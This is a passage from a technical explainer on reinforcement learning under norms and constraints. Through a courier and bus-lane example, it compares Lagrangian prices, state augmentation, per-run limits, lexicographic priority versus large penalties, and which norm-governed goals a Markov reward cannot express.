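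Another remedy is to make the penalty grow faster than the excess. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a term proportional to the square of the policy's excess over the limit. For the courier, with a penalty strength of 40 and a starting price of 0, the best lane probability is 0.35. Their rule then raises the price to 2, which lowers the probability to 0.30. The next two rounds give 0.275 and 0.2625, so the excess halves each time, with no swing. In simulated robot control, the method performed about as well as established ones. But the squared term depends on the policy's average rate of violation, which cannot be determined from a single trip, so this penalty cannot be part of an ordinary reward either.

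### Putting the price or the count into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the agent's behaviour. They add the current price to the state, train a policy to choose actions at every price, and keep updating the price while the agent acts. The courier who alternates one lane trip with three road trips follows such a policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then stay within the limits with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the size of the price steps.

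They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the requirements. Without the price in the state, the agent has to relearn its policy after each switch. In a simpler version of the task, relearning took about 8,000 rounds of training, during which the deficit kept growing.

The reduction to ordinary MDPs is only partial here. During training, the agent solves a separate problem for each fixed price, but a rule outside those problems changes the price. If the agent also planned for how its violations affect later prices, it would be solving a different problem.

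Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, instead add a running total of excess violations, z, to the state. In the courier's case, z rises by 0.75 after a lane trip and falls by 0.25 after a road trip. They define a function Φ(z) that is zero when z is at most 0, grows with the square of z at first, and then grows linearly. The reward for a step is the original reward plus Φ before the step minus Φ after it. Over a whole run, the intermediate Φ terms cancel, leaving the total original reward minus Φ of the final z.

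This is an ordinary reward on the enlarged state, and it never changes. If Φ(z) is z²/2 over the relevant range, a courier who plans 100 trips and gains 4 from each lane trip chooses a final excess of 4, which means 29 lane trips. If she plans 1,000 trips, she takes the lane 254 times. The excess stays at 4 as the number of trips grows, so the share of trips in the lane approaches one in four. Yu and colleagues prove a comparable result for agents that must learn the transition probabilities, where the total excess over T steps grows roughly in proportion to the square root of T.

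### Limits on every run

A cap on the average number of violations allows individual runs to exceed it. Suppose the courier makes eight trips a day and may use the lane twice a day on average. If she takes it with probability 0.25 on each trip, she will use it at least three times on 32 per cent of days.

If the dispatcher means "never more than twice a day", the state must record the trip number and the number of lane trips so far that day, and the lane becomes unavailable once that count reaches two. This is an ordinary MDP with action removal. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this construction is exact for any finite horizon. They add the accumulated cost to the state and remove every action that could push that cost over the budget. If an agent could later run out of safe actions, the search for the best policy must also avoid those dead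 ends, as the deletion procedure does. The courier never reaches a dead end, because the road is always available and doesn't count toward the limit.

An agent doesn't need to randomise when the limit must hold on every run. Every outcome of a coin toss must already stay within the limit, so the agent can always choose the best outcome instead of tossing and lose nothing. But it does need to count its violations. A courier who doesn't know how often she has used the lane today must either avoid it or risk breaking the limit, and McMahan and Zhu show that policies without this count can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

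The same method handles a limit over a moving window, such as "at most one lane trip in any four consecutive trips". The state records how many trips have passed since the last lane trip, counting up to three. The courier then takes the lane on trips 1, 5, 9 and so on, and earns 71.6.

Limiting violations in every run, rather than on average, can reduce the gain considerably when opportunities vary. Suppose a lane trip gains 8 on busy days and 2 on quiet days, and half of all days are busy. Under an average cap of two trips a day, the best policy is to take the lane four times on busy days and never on quiet ones, which gains an average of 16 a day. Under a strict limit of two trips every day, the average gain falls to 10.

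Counting violations adds little computation when each counts as 1, since a budget of two needs a counter with only three values. McMahan and Zhu prove that when violations carry different numbers of penalty points, finding the best policy is NP-complete even with a single state and two actions, because choosing which violations to commit within a points budget is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard. If the designer can tolerate a small overrun, rounding the running total of points keeps the problem manageable so long as no single violation carries too many. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also puts the running total into the state, but penalises breaches through the reward instead of removing actions.

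When the limit is zero, the average cap and the strict limit are equivalent, because the average number of violations can be zero only if no run has a violation.

### Should future violations count for less?

So far, the cap has applied to violations discounted at the same rate as rewards. The discounted total has a clear meaning if the discount factor is the probability that the courier's job continues after each trip. She then makes ten trips on average, and the discounted total of 2.5 is the expected number of violations before the job ends. If the discount factor instead represents impatience for money, it is hard to see why a bus she delays next month should matter less than one she delays today.

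Discounting also gives very different records similar totals. A courier who takes the road for 14 trips and the lane on every trip after that uses only 22.9 per cent of the discounted total, so she satisfies the cap. A courier who takes the lane on trips 1, 2 and 6 has used 24.9 per cent, and cannot take it again until trip 46. As Yu and colleagues note, a limit on the discounted cost need not limit the long-run average. A limit on the long-run average need not limit the discounted cost either. The courier whose price started at 0 settles at one lane trip in four, but her first six trips alone make up 47 per cent of the discounted total.

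Discounting violations less steeply than rewards would not correct this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 for violations and still 0.9 for rewards, and the cap stays at 25 per cent. Early lane trips then yield the most reward per violation, after discounting, because rewards lose their value faster than violations do. The courier takes the lane on her first 28 trips, takes it on the 29th with probability 0.63, and never uses it again. Her discounted reward is about 98, almost as much as if there were no cap. If the cap applied to the long-run average of violations while rewards were still discounted, she could start with a thousand lane trips and still comply, because no finite number of trips affects that average.

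Her policy has the form that Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, found for problems with several discount factors. If any policy meets the limits, there is an optimal policy that may depend on the time and randomise at first, but is stationary and deterministic from some step onwards. Stationary policies alone are no longer enough. The courier's best stationary policy is still to take the lane with probability 0.25, which earns 70.

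The linear program also stops working when the discount factors differ. Each factor has its own occupancy measure, and the requirement that all the measures come from the same policy is not linear in the shares. According to Szepesvári's account of Feinberg's paper, checking whether the limits can be met is NP-hard for m states and 2m − 1 limits with distinct discount factors. That theorem doesn't settle how hard the problem is with only a few factors, such as one for rewards and one for violations.

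## Can norms that outrank reward be replaced by large enough penalties?

Suppose the dispatcher withdraws the cap and tells the courier to use the bus lane as rarely as she can, and to consider her earnings only when choosing between policies with equally few violations. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Under this ordering, no amount of money makes up for a higher expected number of violations.

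No penalty per violation could reproduce the cap, because the best policy under the cap mixes two routes. A ranking is easier to reproduce because its best policy never has to randomise, and in a finite MDP a large enough penalty always selects that policy. It is still difficult to find out how large the penalty must be.

### Choosing in stages

An agent can follow the ranking directly if it keeps two value functions. For each state s and action a, Q_N(s, a) is minus the expected discounted number of violations after taking a, and Q_x(s, a) is the expected discounted reward. In 2022, Neufeld used these in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method that other researchers had developed for problems with several objectives. It chooses an action in three steps:

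1. Cap each value at a threshold, so that all values at or above the threshold tie.
2. Shortlist the actions with the highest capped value for violations.
3. From the shortlist, take an action with the highest capped value for reward.

The reward threshold is infinite, so it never caps a value. Neufeld sets the violation threshold to 0, which also has no effect because Q_N is never positive. The agent therefore follows the strict ranking.

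Suppose again that roadworks divert 5 per cent of the courier's road trips into the bus lane. If she breaks the norm as rarely as possible from the next trip onwards, Q_N is −0.5 for the road and −(1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = −1.45 for the lane, so only the road makes the shortlist. Both actions would meet a threshold of −1.5, so they would tie and she would take the lane for its higher reward. She would do the same on every later trip, and her expected total would be 10 violations instead of 1.45. A looser threshold therefore doesn't cap her total violations, for the same reason that risks accumulate under a δ-shield.

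The reward values in step 3 must assume that the agent will keep choosing from the shortlist later. Otherwise, a lawful street could get a high value only because it leads to the entrance of the bus lane. When the transition probabilities are known, the designer can meet this requirement with the repaired form of action removal, keeping only the actions that minimise expected violations and then solving for reward. Both steps are ordinary MDP problems with deterministic solutions, so the ranking also has a deterministic solution.

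Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not matter as long as the agent keeps the violation value separate from the reward value. A penalty of 100 per violation instead of 1 multiplies every violation value by 100, which leaves their order unchanged.

Neufeld tested the method on a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost, 11 food pellets and a norm against eating the ghost. An agent trained without the norm ate 0.851 ghosts per game and won 68.5 per cent of 1,000 games. The lexicographic agent ate 0.142 ghosts per game and won 82.0 per cent. An agent that used a weighted sum of the two values learned the same policy, so its results were identical. When the normative supervisor also blocked unlawful moves during play, each of these last two agents ate only 0.001 ghosts per game and won 86.3 per cent, so most of their earlier violations had been avoidable and neither had reached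 the lexicographic optimum.

### When every action breaks a norm

In that design, an action that breaks three norms incurs the same penalty as an action that breaks one. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows the problem with the merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas, or hand over its goods if attacked in one. The first dangerous area is unavoidable, so the merchant breaks a norm there whatever it does, and fighting incurs the same penalty as handing over the goods. The merchant fights, because that lets it keep the goods.

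To fix this, Neufeld adds a stage before the agent compares rewards. Among the shortlisted actions, the agent keeps those that break the fewest norms at the present step. The merchant now hands over the goods, because fighting breaks two norms and handing them over breaks one. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant also chose to enter the second, because the way around would have forced it through two more. An agent that considered only the present step would have taken the way around.

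Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected discounted number of steps on which the agent breaks any norm. This differs from minimising the number of violations, because a step counts once however many norms it breaks. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step that breaks three norms counts as 1, while two successive steps that each break one norm count as 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in total. The agent would therefore prefer the three violations to the two. Counting each norm's violations separately avoids this.

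The supervisor uses a theorem prover to work out which norms an action breaks, and running it at every step of training is slow. Neufeld instead runs it in advance on each combination of relevant facts and actions, and stores the number of violations in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. However, the number of combinations can double with each additional fact.

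### Ranking harm above good

The higher objective in a ranking can combine several quantities. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) replace the single reward with four counts: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired. The designer states which moral values are positive or negative and which of them each transition promotes or demotes. The agent first minimises harm, then chooses from the remaining policies one that does the most good.

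An agent that subtracted repaired harm from the harm it caused would be indifferent between doing no harm and doing harm it later repaired. To prevent this, the model adds back a small fraction ε of the repaired harm. Stojanovski and colleagues compare three policies, shown here with ε = 0.1.

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
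| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The blue policy ranks first, then green, then red, although red does the most good. Without ε, blue and green would tie. The design therefore allows a trade-off between causing and repairing harm, but not between harm and good. Stojanovski and colleagues report no experiments with this design.

### Why one large penalty is enough

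An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so a compiled version of the ranking must subtract some penalty w from the reward for each violation. For a fixed starting state, let R(π) be the expected discounted original reward of policy π, and let C(π) be its expected discounted number of violations, with the same discount factor for both. The policy's expected discounted reward in the compiled MDP is then R(π) − wC(π).

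If there are finitely many states and actions, there are also finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the present state. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest values of R among them. Let Δ be the smallest positive difference between any two of their values of C. Any weight above B/Δ gives the compiled MDP exactly the same optimal policies as the ranking:

1. Let π* be the best deterministic policy under the ranking. It has the lowest attainable number of violations, C*.
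2. Any deterministic policy with more violations than π* has at least Δ more. Its penalties are therefore higher by at least wΔ, which is more than B, while its reward is higher by at most B. Its total is lower than that of π*.
3. Any deterministic policy with exactly C* violations incurs the same penalties as π*, so the one with the higher reward has the higher total.
4. A randomised policy's reward and violations are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. It can match the best total only by averaging policies that are all best under the ranking, and it is then also best under the ranking.

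Allowing policies with memory makes no difference, because each has the same occupancy measure as some policy without memory. If every deterministic policy has the same number of violations, Δ does not exist and any penalty weight works.

For the courier without roadworks, B is 100 − 60 = 40 and Δ is 10 − 0 = 10, so any weight above 4 is enough, the same break-even value as before. A courier who takes the lane on one trip in a thousand has only 0.01 more expected violations than one who never does, but this doesn't raise the required weight because her gain is only 0.04.

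The penalty reproduces only the optimal policy, not the ranking of the other policies, and even that depends on the MDP being finite. Suppose the courier can choose any speed, and a speed with probability p of straying into the lane gives her a reward of √p. With a penalty weight of w, her net gain is √p − wp, which is highest when p = 1/(4w²). If w is 10, she accepts a risk of 0.25 per cent. A larger weight lowers that risk, but no finite weight reduces it to zero, as ranking the norm above reward requires.

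### How large the penalty has to be

Now the courier can also choose a third route, an alley worth 7 a trip. On one trip in 10,000, a delivery lorry blocks the alley and forces her into the bus lane.

| Policy | Discounted reward | Discounted violations |
|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 60 | 0 |
| Always the alley | 70 | 0.001 |
| Always the lane | 100 | 10 |

The ranking selects the road. The smallest gap in violations is now 0.001, so the bound B/Δ rises from 4 to 40,000. The bound is a worst case, and here any weight above 10,000 is enough, because taking the alley adds 10 to the reward and 0.001 to the violations. Even 10,000 is 2,500 times the weight that kept her out of the lane before the alley was an option.

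A weight that is large enough may stop being so after a small change in the environment. With a weight of 20,000, the alley's expected penalty is 2 a trip, which makes the alley worth 5, less than the road, so she takes the road. If the lorry then blocks the alley on only one trip in 100,000, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and she switches to the alley. The dispatcher has to raise the penalty to keep her out of the alley, even though it has become safer. An agent that keeps separate values would stay on the road without any adjustment.

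Very large weights can also slow learning when some violations are unavoidable. Suppose the only lawful routes are two roads worth 6 and 7 a trip, and roadworks divert 5 per cent of trips on each road into the bus lane. The second road is better, but a courier who learns from a single combined reward has to detect the difference of 1 despite random penalties. With a weight of 10, she needs about 38 trips on each road before the difference is twice its standard error. With a weight of 1,000, she needs about 380,000, because the number of trips grows with the square of the weight.

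Keeping the values separate lets the courier see the difference in reward after one trip on each road. But her estimates of the two diversion rates will almost never be exactly equal, so a strict ranking will send her down whichever road happens to have had fewer diversions so far. She needs to treat small differences as ties, but too large a tolerance has the same effect as a loose threshold.

### Two ranked norms

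Suppose parking on the pavement is worse than using the bus lane, and both outrank earnings. The designer can apply the proof twice, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Let C₁ count pavement violations and C₂ lane violations, with smallest gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂. A weight w₂ above B/Δ₂ puts the lane norm above reward. The combined total R − w₂C₂ then takes over the role that reward had on its own. If K is the range of C₂, this total varies by at most B + w₂K, so it is enough to choose

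w₁ > (B + w₂K) / Δ₁.

The weights can therefore grow multiplicatively. If B is 40, K is 10 and both gaps are 0.001, the bounds are 40,000 for the lane and about 400 million for the pavement. A third norm of the same kind would need a weight of about 4 trillion, and a fourth about 40 quadrillion. At that size, adding a reward of 1 to a standard 64-bit floating-point number no longer changes it.

These are again worst cases, and the smallest sufficient weights can be far lower. A higher-ranked norm may even need a smaller weight than a lower-ranked one, because the agent's ordinary rewards may already favour the higher norm.

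### Calculating the weights

The bound B/Δ is awkward to calculate directly because it involves every deterministic policy. Neufeld describes an alternative from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), in which Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever there is an "ethical" policy. In this line of work, "ethical" usually means without violations. The proof above doesn't need such a policy, because it compares every alternative with the lowest attainable number of violations, which need not be zero.

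Their method uses convex hull value iteration, which works like ordinary value iteration but keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. The set contains the values of all policies that are optimal for some choice of weights. For the courier with three routes, the lane is optimal for weights below about 3, the alley from there to 10,000, and the road above that. A linear program then finds the smallest weight at which the desired policy beats each of the others by a margin ε:

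60 ≥ 70 − 0.001w + ε and 60 ≥ 100 − 10w + ε.

With ε = 0.001, the answer is 10,001.

Neufeld and colleagues apply this method to the normative restraining bolts of 2024 in their 2025 work on ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer now supplies only the violation formulas and a ranking. Each norm has its own automaton and value function. The task's reward comes last, with a weight of 1, and the linear program minimises the sum of the penalties. The work won an award at IJCAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025).

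The researchers prove that a policy obeying the ranking always exists, and that every optimal policy for the calculated penalties obeys it. If the norms never conflict, meaning every state has an action that is best for all of them, such a policy also minimises the expected discounted violations of each norm separately. These guarantees apply to optimal policies, so an agent that stops learning early may not meet them.

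They tested the method on three sets of norms for the merchant:

- **Conflicting norms.** The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. With only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out, because the way to the market led through a dangerous area. With both, it crossed that area once and avoided the next, although the route through it offered more resources. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering danger.
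- **A norm that applies after a violation.** The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods when attacked. Both are a little under 60 per cent of the penalties that the researchers had found by trial and error in 2024.
- **A change in the norms.** The penalty for extracting wood was 88.1. After 15 steps, a new permission allowed a merchant without wood to extract some. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then left the others alone.

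In the first case, the higher-ranked norm has the lower penalty, probably because reaching the market also earns the merchant a reward that offsets most of the penalty for the first dangerous area. The penalty for missing sunset only has to cover the rest. A designer who assigned penalties by importance alone could easily have given the deadline the larger penalty, which might also have worked but would have been larger than necessary.

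In the third case, the designer uses the separate value functions to switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but not repeat the convex hull calculation. The agent learned these values while the norm was in force, so acting on them after the norm is suspended may not be optimal. An agent that can bring about an exception itself may also do so to avoid obeying the norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this problem norm avoidance.

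The calculation takes a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the convex hull contains a point for every deterministic policy, and the automata multiply the number of states. For the two conflicting norms on a small grid, finding the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

A designer who knows the transition probabilities and needs only a sufficient penalty, not the smallest, can avoid most of this work. The designer first solves an ordinary MDP to find the lowest attainable number of violations, then guesses a penalty and solves the compiled MDP, doubling the penalty and solving again until the solution has that number of violations. That solution also earns the most reward of any policy with so few violations, because a policy with equally few violations and more reward would have had a higher total. Starting from 1, the courier's dispatcher would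 reach a sufficient penalty of 16,384 on the fifteenth attempt.

### When strict priority is too strict

A correctly calculated penalty can still produce unwanted behaviour. In their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision, while a car parked in a garage may carry none. Under a strict ranking, the car therefore stays in the garage, however small the risk and however useful the journey. Similarly, the courier in the alley example gives up 1 unit of reward on every trip to avoid one violation in 10,000 trips.

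The researchers replace the strict ranking with a single score for each policy. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's average game score and its compliance with each norm, each scaled to a maximum of 1. Compliance with a norm counts b times as much as compliance with a norm one rank below it, so the score approaches a strict ranking as b grows. They set b to 10, which means a gain of 0.01 in compliance with the higher norm justifies losing up to 0.1 on the lower one.

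The designer still has to find penalties that lead the agent to a high-scoring policy. Convex hull value iteration is infeasible in the Pac-Man maze, so the experiments tested 100 sets of penalties for each group of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000. For each set, five policies were trained and each played 1,000 games. The simplest case was a norm against eating ghosts. Raising its penalty reduced both violations and the game score until the two levelled off, as the theory predicts once a penalty is large enough. Agents trained with the best penalty, 1,637, ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with about 3.7 without the norm. Their average score fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869, depending on the learning algorithm.

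Another experiment tested two conflicting norms. Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100 and, with lower priority, had to eat no ghosts at all. The ideal is to eat exactly one. When the penalty for eating ghosts was set too high, the agent missed the deadline more often, so a larger penalty than necessary for the lower-priority norm can reverse the ranking.

With the penalties that scored best, an agent trained with the PPO algorithm missed the deadline in 3.6 per cent of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts. An agent trained with the same penalties but the DQN algorithm missed it in 40.6 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. The optimisation problem was the same, so the difference came from how well each algorithm solved it.

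Another test exempted blue ghosts from the ban. As b rose, the agent missed the deadline only slightly less often but ate many more of the ghosts that were still protected. Strictly ranking these norms would have greatly reduced compliance with the lower norm for a slight improvement in the higher one.

### When to keep separate values

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and wants strict priority, keeping a separate value for each rank usually takes less work than using penalties. Each rank requires solving one more ordinary MDP, with fewer actions than the last, and the designer doesn't have to find a weight. Compiling the ranking into penalties makes sense when the result is for another program that accepts only a single reward.

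For an agent that learns by trial and error, the choice between penalties and separate values often depends on the available software. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues went back to a single reward because, as far as they knew, the standard libraries for deep reinforcement learning did not support several objectives. Separate values also take more memory, because the agent stores one value function per norm, and they require a tolerance for treating close values as tied. They are easiest to justify when violations are rare, when norms are added and removed, or when the environment changes too often to keep recalculating the penalties.

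If the dispatcher would accept one violation in 10,000 trips for a faster route, she doesn't want strict priority. She should set the penalty to the amount of reward she would give up to avoid a violation. With a penalty of 1,000 per violation, the courier takes the alley and stays out of the lane.

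## Which norm-governed goals can no reward function express?

No penalty per violation reproduces the dispatcher's cap, and a large penalty reproduces the best policy under strict priority but not the rest of the ranking. However, a designer can assign any number to any combination of state, action and next state, so a different reward function might succeed where a penalty per violation fails. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. It implies that some reward function can always express the goal.

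The hypothesis does not specify what the reward may depend on. If the reward can depend on the whole past, the hypothesis is much easier to satisfy, but the result is not an ordinary MDP. The harder question is which goals a Markov reward can express.

### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a Markov reward. They consider three kinds of task:

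- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice divides the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and no others are. Under a looser standard, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some or all pairs of policies, and their expected totals must agree with her ranking.
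- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a halfway point in under twenty.

For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward can express. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice can also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

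The theorem does not apply to every environment. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, but the courier's depot is a counterexample. The courier has only two deterministic policies there, and a reward can make either or both optimal.

Reward functions cannot express some tasks because the tasks concern states that the agent never reaches. If a dispatcher objects to what a courier would do in a street the courier never enters, no reward can reflect the objection, because the courier's total reward is the same either way. Reward functions cannot express other tasks because the values of different policies are linked. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. No Markov reward makes the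 four policies that do this better than all the others.

### A clerk with two districts

Norms of equal treatment have the same structure. Suppose a clerk handles one application a day, alternating between a north and a south district, and can use procedure A or B. She must use the same procedure in both districts, but either is allowed. Of her four deterministic policies, AA and BB are acceptable, while AB (A in the north, B in the south) and BA are not.

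Suppose some Markov reward makes both AA and BB optimal.

1. AA visits both districts, so A must be a best action in the north and a best action in the south.
2. BB also visits both districts, so B must be a best action in each of them too.
3. In an MDP, whether an action is best depends only on the present state. AB and BA take a best action in each district, so they are also optimal.

Any reward that makes both lawful policies optimal therefore makes the unlawful ones optimal too. This holds even if the choice of procedure affects which district comes next, as long as both lawful policies keep visiting both districts.

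No reward function meets the looser standard either. AA and BB together collect the rewards for A in the north, A in the south, B in the north and B in the south. AB and BA together collect the same four rewards on the same days. The two pairs therefore have the same average value, so the lawful policies cannot both have higher values than the unlawful ones.

These four policies form 15 possible non-empty sets of acceptable policies. A Markov reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal in nine cases, and it can meet the looser standard in 13. The two cases that meet neither standard are the equal-treatment norm and its opposite, which requires a different procedure in each district. Abel and colleagues use the opposite norm as an example.

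The designer could reward only one procedure instead of allowing either. The clerk would then comply, but the designer has to choose the procedure for her. Suppose A earns 5 in the north and 2 in the south, while B earns 3 in the north and 5 in the south. Over two days, AA earns 7, BB earns 8 and the unlawful AB earns 10. A penalty of 3 for using A in the north makes the clerk choose BB, the better lawful policy. If A later earns 4 in the south, AA earns 9 and becomes the better lawful policy, but the same penalty still makes her choose BB.

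### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It treats each state's reward as an unknown. A policy's value is linear in these unknowns because it is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times the policy's discounted visits to that state. The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and to exceed, by a margin ε, the value of every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state. It then uses a linear program to maximize ε, and a suitable reward exists exactly when ε can be positive.

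If each of the clerk's lawful policies, AA and BB, is worth at least ε more than each of the unacceptable policies, AB and BA, then AA and BB together are worth at least 2ε more than AB and BA together. But the two sums are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, which includes the set of acceptable policies. If a norm forbids little, there may be too many acceptable policies to list, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. A version of the problem in which the reward can take only finitely many values is NP-hard.

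Abel and colleagues tested whether reward functions could express randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This trend may not hold in other environments, but the equal-treatment norm fits it, because its two acceptable policies differ in every state.

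### Remembering the first choice

In the clerk's case, the solution is a product MDP that records which procedure she used first. The record can be "none yet", "A" or "B". The designer then sets a penalty of 4 for each later application she handles with the other procedure.

If she starts with A, switching to B in the south earns her 3 more but incurs a penalty of 4. If she starts with B, switching to A in the north earns her 2 more but incurs the same penalty. She therefore never switches, and her first choice determines which lawful policy she follows. With the original earnings she chooses B. If A becomes worth 4 in the south, she chooses A, with no change to the penalty. If the two procedures earn the same, both lawful policies are optimal and any policy that switches is worse, as the norm requires.

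The same repair works for the opposite norm. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a follow-up paper by Abel and others does this with a simple procedure for constructing extra state. Designers can also keep the record in a reward machine, an automaton that produces the reward. *FORM* (2025), a method for learning reward machines, uses the machine's state as an external memory.

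If the norm is "treat like cases alike", the number of possible values of the record grows quickly with the number of kinds of case. With 20 kinds of application, each with its own first procedure, the record has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible values.

### Best policies and full rankings

If the goal is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, a Markov reward can always express it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give the simplest such reward, which a designer can write down only if they already know the policy. It is +1 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other.

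In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply the stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones. They consider goals that rank policies by several expected totals, such as earnings and violations. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no fixed penalty per violation gives the right ranking, no other Markov reward on the same states will.

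They use this theorem to show that Markov rewards cannot reproduce caps or strict priorities, except in degenerate cases. The courier who can use only the lane or the road is one of the exceptions for strict priority. Each extra violation raises her earnings by exactly 4, so any penalty above 4 per violation ranks all her policies by number of violations, as strict priority does.

The exception disappears when she can also use the alley, which is worth 7 a trip and forces her into the lane once in 10,000 trips. The relevant comparison is between always taking the alley and a policy that takes the lane with probability 0.00009 and the road otherwise.

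| Policy | Discounted reward | Discounted violations | Total at a price of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Always the alley | 70 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Road, with a rare lane trip | 60.0036 | 0.0009 | 42.0 |

No finite penalty for violations ranks every pair of options correctly. With a penalty of 20,000, the road correctly ranks first, but the alley ranks above the rare lane trip even though it involves more violations. A penalty above about 100,000 corrects this pair, but moving the lane probability closer to 0.0001 then produces another pair that is ranked wrongly under the new penalty.

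The same theorem shows that Markov rewards cannot express most goals that protect whoever is worst off. Suppose a clerk can serve only one of two districts each day and must make the worse-served district as well off as possible. Choosing the district by a fair coin toss each day is optimal. However, any Markov reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to serve the same district every day and neglect the other.

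### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. They then prove that a Markov reward expresses the preferences if and only if these satisfy five axioms:

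- **Completeness.** Of any two distributions, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is preferred.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
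- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ(t).

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for their theory of expected utility. They ensure that each history h has a utility u(h) and that the agent prefers the distribution with the higher average. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which that step changes the utility, but this may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom removes the dependence by requiring

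u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t. The discount here may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers more than MDPs with a fixed discount factor.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use an axiom that is easier to interpret, memorylessness, which requires that a shared past never changes the preference between two possible futures. Together with the first four axioms, it implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier applied to everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, reduces this to a plain sum of rewards.

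The equal-treatment norm violates memorylessness. In the south, the clerk should prefer A if she used A in the north, and B if she used B there, so no fixed preference fits both cases. If the state includes her first choice, the two cases become different states and the conflict disappears.

### Caps and strict priority

Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained MDP can violate both independence and continuity. An example is a courier who makes a single trip and may use the lane with a probability of at most one quarter.

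We can test independence by comparing taking the road for certain with tossing a fair coin to choose between the lane and the road. The coin toss breaks the cap, so the road is better. If we then mix each option half and half with taking the road, the first option is still the road for certain, which earns 6. The second uses the lane with probability one quarter, which is within the cap and earns 7, so the preference reverses.

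Continuity fails for these three options, ranked from best to worst: using the lane with probability one quarter, using the road, and using the lane for certain. Any mixture of the best and worst options that gives the worst a positive probability breaks the cap, so it ranks below the road. With zero probability on the worst, the mixture is just the best option, which ranks above the road. So no mixture is exactly as good as the road, as continuity would require.

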